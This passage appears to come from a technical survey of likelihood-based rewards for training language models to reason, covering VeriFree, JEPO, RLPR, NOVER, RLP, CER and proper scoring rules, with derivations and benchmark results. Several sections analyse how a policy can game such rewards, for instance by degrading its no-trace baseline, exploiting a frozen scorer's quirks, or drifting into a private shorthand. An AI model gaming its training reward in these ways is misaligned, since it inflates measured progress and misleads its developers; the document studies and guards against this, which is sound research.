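VeriFree removes the variance that comes from sampling an answer after each trace. Suppose that half of the traces give the reference a probability of 0.2 and the other half give it 0.6. The binary reward then has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The VeriFree reward has the same mean but a variance of only 0.04, which comes entirely from differences between traces. The remaining 0.20 of the binary reward's variance is the average variance from sampling an answer after a given trace. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a single sample, the variance of VeriFree's gradient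 estimate is never greater than that of the binary estimate. The proof splits the binary estimate's variance into a part due to the trace and a part due to the answer, and VeriFree keeps only the part due to the trace. Tang and colleagues prove the same inequality for groups of attempts with a leave-one-out baseline.

Both proofs assume that exactly one string is correct, but a practical verifier accepts "8/5", "1.6" and the same fraction in typesetting code. If the model gives "8/5" a probability of 0.5 and "1.6" a probability of 0.4, such a verifier passes 90% of its answers, while VeriFree gives a reward of only 0.5 when the reference reads "8/5". A trace that steers the model towards fractions would raise the reward without making the model more accurate. Summing over all equivalent strings would remove this effect, but Tang and colleagues point out that listing them takes a lot of work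 and may not be possible. Zhou and colleagues approximated this sum by sampling answers from a stronger model and keeping those that a rule-based checker accepted. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with these sets of answers improved its results slightly.

The reward also depends on tokenization. A tokenizer may merge the last character before the answer with the characters that follow, so cutting the text between them and inserting the reference can produce a token sequence that the model would never have sampled. Zhou and colleagues end the trace just before the last character of the opening answer tag, where their tokenizers never merge characters. Training became unstable when they cut after the full tag instead.

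### Averaging over the tokens of the answer

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long references produce large rewards. Dividing by the length $\lvert a^*\rvert$ looks like a harmless correction, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it as a different weighting of the examples in the dataset. That is accurate if each prompt determines the length of its reference. If a prompt could have references of several lengths, the division also changes the best report. The expected reward is then $\sum_a\frac{q(a)}{\lvert a\rvert}\log p(a)$, and its maximum lies at

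$$p(a)\;\propto\;\frac{q(a)}{\lvert a\rvert}.$$

Suppose a short answer of one token and a full sentence of four tokens are equally likely. The weights are 0.5 and 0.125, so the best report is 0.8 for the short answer and 0.2 for the sentence. Its average reward is −0.31, compared with −0.43 for the honest report of 0.5 each. This result is also a derivation. The bias is largest where references differ most in style, as in answers to open questions.

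All attempts at a prompt share one reference, so length normalisation divides every reward in the group by the same number. This factor cancels out of the trace's update when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. But dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect similar to that of length normalisation, because it gives more weight to references on which the group's rewards happen to lie close together. Strictly, the guarantee for the log score holds for the plain leave-one-out baseline and not for GRPO.

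Length normalisation harms JEPO more. Tang and colleagues report that their method does not work well on proofs if they divide the reference's log-probability by its length. A likely reason is that JEPO averages probabilities over traces before it takes the logarithm. Suppose a reference of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −50 after one trace and −60 after another. The better trace makes the reference about 22,000 times more probable, so it supplies nearly all of the average. After division by 100, the values are −0.5 and −0.6, whose exponentials are 0.61 and 0.55, so the two traces count almost equally.

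RLPR bases its reward on a different function, the average of the token probabilities without a logarithm. For one-token answers, this is the linear score. For longer answers of equal length, it rewards certainty about the most likely next token at each position. Its advantage over VeriFree is numerical. For the earlier 200-token reference with a probability of 0.8 per token, the average is 0.8, while VeriFree's product is vanishingly small. One badly predicted token can bring the product close to zero but lowers the average by at most $1/\lvert a^*\rvert$.

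### Bounding the loss from a bad token

Because the log score has no lower bound, one odd symbol can outweigh the rest of a reference. Clipping each token's log-probability at −2 caps this loss, but it also caps the penalty for false certainty. In the example with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, a model that reports certainty in A now earns

$$0.7\times0+0.3\times(-2)=-0.600,$$

which is slightly more than the −0.611 for honesty. Clipping at −2 is therefore not proper. With two one-token answers, the best report equals the belief as long as neither answer is more than about 69% likely, and then jumps to certainty.

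The distortion is larger when there are more possible tokens. If ten tokens are equally likely, the honest report gives each a probability of 0.1, whose logarithm is −2.3, so the clipped reward is −2 whichever token occurs. Dividing the probability equally among any three of the ten and ignoring the other seven earns −1.73 on average. A lower floor would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the reward would still be the same for every probability below the floor.

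Strictly proper scores with a bounded loss do exist. The Brier and spherical scores can each be seen as the linear score with a correction that removes the gain from exaggeration. Applied to one token $a^*_t$, with $\pi_v$ for the model's probability of token $v$ at that position, they are

$$S_{\text{Brier}}=2\pi_{a^*_t}-\sum_v\pi_v^2,\qquad S_{\text{spherical}}=\frac{\pi_{a^*_t}}{\sqrt{\sum_v\pi_v^2}}.$$

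For a model whose belief is 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.58 if it reports that belief and 0.40 if it reports certainty. The corresponding spherical scores are 0.76 and 0.70. Both scores require a sum over the vocabulary, but the forward pass has already computed the probabilities, so they add little computation.

Strictly proper scores share an optimum, but Shao and colleagues (2024) found that they are not interchangeable in training. When translation and summarisation models were trained from scratch, they learned fastest with the log score and reached the best results on all three datasets, while the Brier score came last. But models that had already learned with the log score improved when they were fine-tuned with the Brier or spherical score. On English–German translation, fine-tuning raised a standard model's BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.6 to 28.0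 with the Brier score and 28.1 with the spherical score. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, replacing the log score with the Brier score during instruction tuning raised the result on another English–German test from 25.4 to 29.2.

The gains probably don't come from better probabilities overall. When the standard model was fine-tuned, its log score on test data fell markedly while BLEU rose. In the same English–German comparison, an improper loss from *Beyond MLE*, designed to sharpen the model's distribution, reached 27.8 BLEU, which also beat training with the log score.

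A bounded score can also offer too little reward for honesty about rare outcomes. In an example from Shao and colleagues, the target distribution gives one label a probability of 0.901 and each of 99 others 0.001. If a model instead gives the first label a probability of 1, its expected spherical score barely falls, from 0.9011 to 0.9010. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.812 to 0.802, and its expected log score from −0.78 to minus infinity. A designer worried about outlying tokens could still reward traces with the token-level Brier score and keep strict properness.

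### One trace or several

The log reward grades each trace separately. Suppose that one trace gives the reference a probability of 0.9 and another, equally likely, gives it 0.1. The average log reward is

$$\tfrac12(\log0.9+\log0.1)=-1.20.$$

Averaged over both traces, the probability of the reference is 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. This is 0.51 higher than the average of the two traces' log-probabilities. The difference is called the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The one-sample log reward in effect penalizes the model whenever its traces give the reference different probabilities.

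Tang and colleagues express the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over traces is from the same distribution reweighted by how well each trace predicts the reference. In the example, the policy writes the two traces equally often and the reweighted proportions are 0.9 and 0.1, so the divergence is 0.51, which equals the gap.

JEPO reduces the penalty for disagreement between traces by averaging the reference answer's probability over $G$ traces before taking the logarithm. The expected reward rises with $G$ and, under mild conditions, approaches the logarithm of the overall answer probability. In the earlier example, the policy ends 70% of its traces with probability 0.99 on A and the rest with 0.99 on B, while the references are split 70 to 30 between A and B. The policy's expected reward is −1.94 with one trace, −0.88 with four and −0.61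 in the limit. With the group sizes used in practice, JEPO therefore still favours some agreement between traces, but much less strongly than the one-sample reward does.

JEPO's multi-sample reward also distributes credit differently. It measures an attempt's contribution by how much the group's reward changes when that attempt is left out. Suppose the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one attempt and 0.1 after each of three others. The good attempt then has an advantage of 1.10 and each poor one −0.20, compared with 2.20 and −0.73 under the one-sample log reward with a leave-one-out baseline. JEPO therefore penalizes a poor attempt relatively less when another has succeeded, which leaves the policy freer to try different approaches.

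### The two parts of the update

The function of the likelihood also determines how strongly training adjusts the answer after a given trace. For any differentiable reward $f(p)$, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+f'(p)\,p\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

For the log-probability, $f'(p)\,p=1$, so this is the earlier gradient of the log reward, with a weight of $\log p$ on the trace part and 1 on the supervised answer part. For VeriFree both weights equal $p$, so both parts of the update are close to zero when the reference is very improbable. The 2023 paper by Shao and colleagues identifies the same difficulty for convex functions in general, because their slope stays bounded as $p$ approaches zero and so can't compensate for the factor $p$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge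 the trace's update again, but long answers have probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude. A reference with a log-probability of −45 after one trace and −50 after another is about 150 times more probable after the first, so the best attempt in a group would receive nearly all the credit.

The constant weight on the answer part of the log reward may teach a model to disregard its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues, who suspect this, describe a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference is 6. The log reward still trains the model at full strength to answer 6 after that trace, whereas VeriFree gives such a trace little weight. The log reward is right for calibration, because a model whose arithmetic often fails should leave some probability for answers other than the one it derived. But this can weaken the link between the trace and the answer, which a designer may also want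 to preserve.

A designer can weight the two parts independently. Tang and colleagues found that a weight between 0 and 0.01 on the answer part worked best for short mathematical answers, where a larger weight seemed to encourage memorisation. For proofs, a weight near 1 was better, and removing the answer part made the model level off at a worse likelihood. They suggest that a trace for a short problem nearly contains the answer, while a trace for a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself. Changing the weight changes the objective, so the update is no longer the gradient of the expected log score.

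### What the training comparisons found

The broadest comparison is by Kwiatkowski and colleagues (February 2026), who trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain about 7,000 and 39,000 mathematics problems with short answers. Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (proofs) supply about 50,000 examples each, mostly with long answers. On the short-answer datasets, they sampled 32 attempts per prompt and averaged each result over two runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always takes its most likely token (greedy) and when it samples at temperature 1. It also gives the perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token of the reference, so lower is better.

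| Greedy / sampled / perplexity | Binary | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 / 13.9 | 43.3 / 34.7 / 2.2 | 44.2 / 41.4 / 7.1 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 / 8.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 / 1.6 | 56.5 / 53.3 / 5.9 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 / 16.9 | 32.4 / 18.0 / 2.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 / 10.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 / 34.9 | 37.9 / 25.8 / 1.8 | 38.7 / 36.8 / 15.3 |

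The results fit the theory closely. A model with calibrated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is right 70% of the time if it always gives its likeliest answer, but only 58% of the time if it samples. A model that has learned to put all its probability on one answer is equally accurate either way. The models trained with log-probability match the others under greedy decoding but fall behind under sampling, by nearly 7 points for Llama on MATH and about 13 for Qwen on DeepScaleR. Their perplexity is far lower because they keep some probability on the reference when they are wrong. A deployed system can easily avoid the drop in accuracy by decoding greedily, but greedy decoding cannot restore usable probabilities to a model that was trained towards certainty.

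Differences in greedy accuracy are too small to rank the rewards. The log reward scored higher than the binary reward in three of the four settings with 32 attempts per prompt, but the binary reward scored higher in three of the four with four attempts, and some of these averages varied by more than two points between runs. Averaging the log-probability over tokens made little difference on any dataset. Using the average token probability as the reward gave results between the extremes, with a perplexity of 3.0 and a sampled accuracy of 38.4% for Llama on MATH.

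Kwiatkowski and colleagues also averaged the answer probability over 32 traces, which gives an estimate of the Jensen gap. For Llama on MATH, this averaging raised the average log-probability per token from −0.79 to −0.68 under the log reward and from −1.97 to −1.32 under the probability reward. The probability of the reference thus varied much less between traces after training with the log reward. JEPO, which they ran only with four attempts per prompt, had a higher sampled accuracy than the one-sample log reward in all four settings and a worse single-trace perplexity, again as one would expect if variation between traces is penalized less. They saw no strong difference in greedy accuracy and judged the extra complexity unjustified.

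The plain probability reward failed on long answers. Llama's perplexity on NuminaProof was 3.62 both before and after training with the probability reward, compared with 3.04 after training with the log reward. On Alpaca, the probability reward raised Llama's perplexity from 3.85 to 4.84, while the log reward lowered it to 2.56. However, the log reward did no better than supervised fine-tuning without reasoning traces, and the traces shrank to a few tokens during training.

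Tang and colleagues found more favourable results for reasoning on long answers. They trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on proofs, and at both sizes JEPO gave the test references a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, these runs were about ten times longer than their own and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. The results are compatible if useful traces for proofs take a long time to learn, though the models also differed in size. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues first got a model used to answering after a trace, its traces remained longer, but it still only matched supervised fine-tuning within their budget.

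The longer runs also show that a likelihood reward can be useful alongside a verifier. Tang and colleagues estimated that their checker, built on the algebra software Sympy, could not assess at least 40% of a set of about 22,000 mathematics problems. They used the binary reward on problems where at least one attempt passed the checker and JEPO on the rest. When scored by the checker alone, the combination improved about as fast as binary training. It did better than binary training when a language model also judged the answers that the checker had rejected.

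Most of the evidence for VeriFree comes from short answers. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 general questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with a trained verifier, while the smallest model did equally well with both. On the same data, JEPO's traces shrank to almost nothing and the model ended up worse than before training. On a cleaner set of mathematics problems, JEPO scored 83.0% on MATH-500 and 39.0% on the harder Minerva test, close to VeriFree's 84.6% and 42.7%. The formula Zhou and colleagues give for JEPO is its one-sample version, so these results may reflect the ordinary log reward more than the multi-sample one. VeriFree also remained effective on a dataset that included longer answers, but these were not proofs.

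Two newer papers keep the log score but change how it is used in training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (September 2026) trains the answer distribution that follows a trace, and one of its variants uses the log score. On MMLU-Pro, traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 118 tokens before this training and 121 after it, so the log score need not shorten reasoning on short-answer questions. *GeneralThinker* treats the log-likelihood reward as a constant when it computes the gradient, which removes the supervised part of the gradient for the reference. Training with this reward alone matched training with a binary reward on seven mathematics and science tests, where both averaged 31.5%, and beat it on four general tests, 36.4% to 34.6%.

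The full *GeneralThinker* method then divides the credit for a trace among its tokens. It gives the model a second prompt that contains the reference answer, and compares each token's probability under that prompt with its probability under the original model without the answer. Tokens that the answer makes more likely receive more credit, within limits that keep any token's advantage from changing sign. This raised the averages to 34.0% and 37.0%. More than half of the gain on the mathematics and science tests came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30% and each problem is worth 2.5 points. All of these scores use greedy decoding, so they would not show a loss of calibration. The properness of the log score also does not extend to the added term, because that term depends on the wording of the trace and not only on the answer distribution it produces.

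## Choosing the scorer and the baseline

The model that computes the likelihood of the reference answer determines what the policy can change to increase its reward. If that model is frozen, the policy can change only the text of its trace. If the policy scores itself, it can also change the likelihood it assigns to the answer given that text. Many methods subtract a baseline, the likelihood of the answer without a trace, and the policy may be able to change this baseline too.

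### Better traces or better reading

In VeriFree, RLPR and the plain log-probability reward, the policy scores its own traces, so the reward can rise because the policy has become better at reading traces, even if it writes them no better. Suppose a trace breaks off halfway through a calculation. After reading it, the untrained model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.2, while the trained model gives it 0.6. The reward has risen, but the trace is no clearer to anyone else. The supervised part of the gradient trains this reading skill directly. Some methods drop that part by treating the reward as a constant, but the model still uses the same weights to write and read traces, so a change in one skill can alter the other. A designer could separate the two effects by rescoring the trained policy's traces with a frozen copy of the starting model. If the reward rises under the policy's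 own scoring but not under the copy's, the increase comes from better reading.

Self-scoring has the advantage of grading the model that people will use. The guarantee for the log score applies to the scorer's answer distribution, because that distribution is the report. If a different model does the scoring, the reward favours traces that bring that model's probabilities close to the reference frequencies, and the policy's own answer probabilities don't affect the reward. This can distort the wording of a trace. Suppose 70% of the references are A, and a scorer that overweights the trace gives A a probability of 0.95 after "probably A" and 0.7 after "possibly A". The second wording has a higher expected reward, although the first describes the evidence better.

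One model's likelihoods can often help judge another model's traces, at least before any training on the reward. *RLPR* tested this on a publicly released model's responses, which human annotators had marked as correct or incorrect. It measured AUC, the probability that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half. On 50 general questions, a rule-based verifier had an AUC of 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69. Likelihoods from Qwen2.5 models did better, and even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, beat the trained verifier on these questions and on 50 mathematics problems.

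After RLPR training on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, up from 40.9%. The same model reached 52.6% when trained with a rule-based verifier and 49.4% with VeriFree. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 42.3% with RLPR and 38.5% with the rule-based verifier. These benchmarks measure only final-answer accuracy, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the model writing better reasoning traces and how much came from it getting better at reading them.

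### Scorers outside the training loop

A frozen scorer makes sense when a frozen model will also use the trace. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, built such a system for writing the next chapter of a book. The policy receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of events so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and produces a detailed plan, from which a frozen copy of the starting model writes the chapter. During training, the same copy scores the plan by how much the plan helps it predict the human author's chapter.

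Their reward, called VR-CLI, starts from the percentage by which the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity:

$$I=100\times\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(a^*\mid x,\text{plan})}{\mathrm{PPL}(a^*\mid x)}\right).$$

The reward is 0 if perplexity falls by less than 0.05%, 0.5 if it falls by 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything larger. These percentages look small because perplexity is an average per token. For a chapter of 2,000 tokens, a 2% reduction makes the whole text about $10^{17}$ times more probable. The steps helped early in training, when large improvements were rare, but they also remove any incentive to improve a plan further once it reduces perplexity by 2%.

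The data came from 30 books published in or after 2024, with 1,004 chapters for training and four books held out for testing. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's plans made the true chapters 0.06% less predictable on average. After training, people who work in creative writing compared the resulting chapters in pairs. The estimated probability that they would prefer the trained system's chapters was 76.5% against chapters written without a plan and 64.7% against chapters written from an untrained model's plans. Each pair of systems was compared only 20 times, so the 64.7% is within sampling error of an even split. Across 60 comparisons, perplexity improvement had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human preference, so it is a usable but weak proxy for quality.

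A frozen scorer can also come from a different model family. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* uses Qwen3-8B and the far larger Kimi K2.6 to score forecasts of how 1,363 equations from 138 recent papers continue. Under both scorers, GPT-5.5's forecasts scored highest, followed by those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nano, and more reasoning effort raised the average score within each family. Because the two scorers are unrelated, their agreement makes the ranking less likely to reflect one model's quirks. However, the experiment involved no training, and a policy trained against a frozen scorer could learn to exploit its quirks.

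### A scorer that follows the policy

*NOVER* (2025) objects to frozen scorers because they become mismatched with the policy as it learns. Its scorer, called a proxy, begins as a copy of the policy and moves a tenth of the way towards the policy's current weights every 100 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the starting weights still make up about 35% of the proxy. The policy can therefore influence its own scorer, but only after a delay. If the policy developed a private shorthand, it would receive little reward for using it at first, and more as the proxy became more like the policy.

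The reward depends on how the attempts at a prompt rank by the perplexity of the reference. For questions with an objective answer, only the best attempt earns a reward, while for open-ended tasks every attempt gets a score based on its rank. Ranking prevents a few prompts with extreme values from dominating the update, but the reward is no longer proper. Suppose 70% of the references are A, and one trace leads the scorer to give A a probability of 0.7 while another leads it to give 0.95. The overconfident trace ranks first whenever the reference is A, which is 70% of the time.

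In an ablation, training with only this reward and a reward for correct formatting failed in two ways. Some runs produced overlong, garbled traces, and others shrank the trace to little more than a keyword, such as the problem's subject. Synchronising the proxy with the policy made both failures much less common. Training became stable when the method also rewarded attempts that were both shorter and lower in perplexity than others, and gave no reward to badly formatted attempts.

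*NOVER* attributes both failures to the mismatch between proxy and policy, but its formula could also explain the overlong traces. Before taking the exponential, it divides the average log loss per reference token by $1+\log|z|$, where $|z|$ is the length of the trace. With natural logarithms, this divisor is 5.6 for a trace of 100 tokens and 7.9 for one of 1,000. The longer trace can therefore have a 41% higher log loss and still tie with the shorter one. The term meant to correct for length favours long traces, which may be why *NOVER* needed the brevity reward.

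The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on seven datasets covering general reasoning, story writing, social intelligence and translation. Most training sets had 2,000 examples or fewer. The larger model averaged 47.3%, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples and 31.1% before training. A model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek R1 averaged 39.6%, but it had not been trained on these tasks.

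NOVER did worse than supervised fine-tuning on questions with a false premise, such as what a character thinks of a conversation they never heard. The larger model scored 23.4% on these questions with NOVER and 29.7% with fine-tuning. The untrained model's responses rarely raised the possibility that such a question might have no answer, so training had few good responses to reinforce.

### Subtracting the likelihood without the trace

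Some references are easy to predict without any reasoning, so a high likelihood does not prove that the trace helped. An obvious remedy is to subtract the log-likelihood that the scorer gives the reference without a trace:

$$r(z)=\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)-\log\pi(a^*\mid x).$$

If the second term is fixed, it works like any other baseline. It leaves the best trace the same and only reduces noise, which subtracting the group mean already does. *NOVER* proves that VR-CLI's percentage improvement likewise gives the same update as plain perplexity if GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. VR-CLI's thresholds break this equivalence because the baseline then determines which improvements reach 1% or 2%.

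RLPR scores a trace by the average probability the policy gives the reference answer's tokens after that trace. It then subtracts the same average computed without a trace, and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose the score without a trace is 0.5 and four traces score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the update no longer distinguishes the two worst traces. If all four scored below 0.5, the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

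In an ablation, removing this correction lowered RLPR's accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva. The subtraction itself can't explain the drop, since GRPO would have cancelled it. The benefit must come from replacing negative values with zero, from how that replacement affects a filter that discards prompts whose rewards vary little, or from chance.

### When the policy can lower the baseline

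If the baseline changes during training, the model can also raise its reward by getting worse at answering without a trace. Suppose the reference answer has a log-likelihood of −3 without a trace and −1 with one, for a gain of 2. If training lowers the first number to −5 and leaves the second unchanged, the gain doubles to 4, even though the model is no better at answering with a trace.

The danger is greatest when the gradient passes through the baseline. The update then contains the term $-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)$, which directly trains the model to assign the reference a lower probability when answering without reasoning. Treating the reward as a constant removes this term. Comparing attempts within a group also helps, because they all share the baseline, so lowering it doesn't increase the credit assigned to any of them.

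*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reward to ordinary pretraining text. It picks a random position in a document, has the model write a thought about what comes next, and measures how much the thought raises the log-probability of the next token. The current model computes the probability after the thought. The baseline comes from a slow-moving average of the model's past weights, updated at each step to 99.9% of its previous value plus 0.1% of the current weights.

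They argue that the policy cannot profitably degrade this baseline, because the policy would have to get worse first and the reward would penalise it for that. The argument is incomplete, since a model can get worse at predicting without a thought while remaining good at predicting with one, as in the example above. A stronger safeguard follows from their own formula for the advantage, which is algebraically the leave-one-out formula. For thoughts $z_1,\dots,z_G$ at the same position, with next token $y$,

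$$A_i=r(z_i)-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r(z_j)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_i)-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_j).$$

Because the baseline cancels out, the policy cannot gain by lowering it, and the baseline's averaging speed cannot affect training either. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four speeds and got overall average scores between 38.8% and 39.5%, with the highest at their default setting. If the code follows the published algorithm, these differences are noise.

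The table compares the safeguards.

| Method | Scorer after the trace | Baseline without a trace | Can the policy gain by lowering the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR-CLI | Frozen starting copy | Same copy, computed before training | No, the baseline is fixed |
| NOVER | Slowly updated proxy | None | No, there is no baseline |
| RLPR | Current policy | Current policy | Not directly, but a lower baseline changes which rewards become zero |
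| RLP | Current policy | Slow average of past weights | No, the baseline cancels within each group |

Even when the baseline cancels from the update, a designer who uses the reported gain to choose between checkpoints could still select a model that has become worse at predicting text without a reasoning trace. Reporting the likelihoods with and without a trace separately would reveal this. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 5.83 to 4.48 during training, but they attribute the fall to the usefulness of the traces, so the figure doesn't establish that prediction without a trace also improved.

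RLP's benchmark results are strong. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 36.0% after RLP on a billion tokens of pretraining text, compared with 30.9% after ordinary next-token training on the same text and 30.3% before any of this training. After identical further training, the RLP model still led by 42.5% to 39.9%. Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation, so another comparison gave both methods the same amount. RLP on 170 million tokens reached 43.4%, while next-token training on 6 billion reached 38.0%. For a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, RLP raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%, though further training narrowed its lead over the model trained without RLP to less than three points. Because the baseline cancels, these results support rewarding thoughts by log-likelihood but are not evidence for subtracting the baseline.

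### Why the gain is not Shannon information

Hatamizadeh and colleagues call their reward "information gain", a term that usually refers to mutual information. But they state in their appendix that the thought and the next token are independent given the preceding text, so the thought adds no Shannon information about the token. The same is true of any trace written from the prompt alone.

The expected reward can still be positive. With $q$ for the distribution of references and $p_z$ for the prediction after the trace, as before, and $p_0$ for the prediction without one, the expected gain is

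$$\mathbb{E}_{a^*\sim q}[r(z)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_z).$$

The gain can never exceed the first term, the error of the prediction without a trace. That error is zero for an ideal predictor, so a positive gain measures how far the trace makes up for the scorer's limited computation.

The conclusion changes if the model writing the trace has more context than the scorer. In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, the forecasting model is given 10,000 characters of the source paper from before the equation, while the scorer's prompt contains little more than the equation's visible beginning. A forecast can then give the scorer Shannon information it lacks, even by copying a nearby formula. The benchmark therefore compares each forecast with both an empty prompt and an equally long passage copied from the source paper.

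*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a notion of information that allows for limited computation. Its example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but someone who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Decrypting the messages adds no Shannon information but makes the existing information usable. To capture this, the theory fixes a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all networks of a certain design, and defines entropy as the lowest expected log loss that any member can achieve:

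$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Y\mid X)\big].$$

The usable information that a trace adds to a prompt is the reduction in this loss, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,Z)$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this reduction equals the ordinary conditional mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that transforming the input can increase usable information without violating the data-processing inequality, because the transformation creates no Shannon information.

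Usable information lacks several guarantees of mutual information. Processing can increase it, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits the reward for a rewritten trace. It is also not symmetric. A limited predictor can easily compute a product from its two prime factors, but may learn almost nothing about the factors from the product. And because usable information depends on $\mathcal V$, a trace that is informative for one scorer may be useless to another.

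A likelihood reward also does not meet the definition, which assumes the best predictor in the family. *Data Checklist* notes that training a neural network does not necessarily find that predictor, and a reward uses one network with its current weights. If this network has had little training in answering without a trace, even an empty phrase could produce a gain. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adds that the measure can be negative for single examples, which means that the model would have predicted better without the input. The slightly harmful plans in the story experiment show that an actual scorer's average gain can also be negative.

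*Mecha-nudges for Machines* also notes that estimates of usable information assume predictors are fitted and tested on the same data distribution. Reinforcement learning violates this assumption because the policy's traces change as it learns. A frozen scorer will increasingly score traces unlike those it was fitted to. If the policy scores its own traces, the predictor changes along with them.

### Scoring the generated answer

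The rewards above insert the reference after a trace and ignore the answer that the policy would have written itself. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the generated answer instead, again with the policy as the scorer. Their reward, CER, is the expected probability of the reference over the traces that could have led to the generated answer $a$. They estimate it from $M$ sampled traces:

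$$\rho(a,a^*)\approx\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)}.$$

This is an average of the reference's probability over traces, weighted by how likely each trace makes the generated answer. Two wordings of the same answer tend to be likely after the same traces, so both can earn a high reward.

Their example question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". In a hypothetical case with three traces, two give "No" a probability of 0.5, "It is not deterministic" 0.4 and "Yes" 0.05. The third gives "Yes" 0.9 and the other two answers 0.05 each. The rewards are then 0.48 for "No", 0.47 for the paraphrase and 0.10 for "Yes". An exact-match verifier would give both the paraphrase and the wrong answer zero.

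Xiao and colleagues prove that CER has the same expected value as the exact-match reward, and in this example both average 0.35. CER therefore offsets the credit it gives the paraphrase by lowering the reward for the reference's own wording from 1 to 0.48. Relative to the average, the paraphrase has an advantage of +0.12 under CER and −0.35 under exact match. The two methods update the model differently despite their equal expected rewards because CER treats $\rho$ as a constant, although $\rho$ depends on the policy. Even under CER, the paraphrase would earn nothing if the model stopped giving the word "No" any probability.

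CER detects whether two answers follow the same traces, not whether they mean the same thing. If every trace left the model evenly divided between "Yes" and "No", both answers would receive 0.5 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. In an example from training, the reference was 14, and the wrong answer 13 received 0.313 while 94 received almost nothing. Partial credit may be reasonable for a near miss, but any other error would also get it if it came from traces that favoured the right answer too. The reward also depends only on the generated answer, so a careful trace and a lucky guess receive the same reward if they end in identical text.

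Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and, separately, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests and two general ones.

| Model and training data | Exact match | VeriFree | Rule-based verifier | Trained verifier | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, general | 46.5 | 44.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 48.7 |
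| 8B, general | 49.5 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| 4B, mathematics | 40.5 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.6 |
| 8B, mathematics | 44.7 | 48.5 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 50.8 |

Exact match, VeriFree and CER have the same expected reward for a given policy, but their results differ by up to seven points, so the form of the update evidently matters as well as the objective. CER beats the verifiers by about a point or less on general data, and only matches the rule-based verifier on mathematics. The general tests are multiple-choice, so they don't directly measure how well a model writes free-form answers, which CER was designed for.

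The method also needs more computation, because it scores each distinct answer after every sampled trace. With 16 traces, training the smaller model on general data took 67 hours, compared with 59 for VeriFree and 55 for the rule-based verifier. Using four traces to compute the reward cut the time to 56 hours and lowered the average from 48.7% to 48.0%.

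## Asking the model to state its confidence

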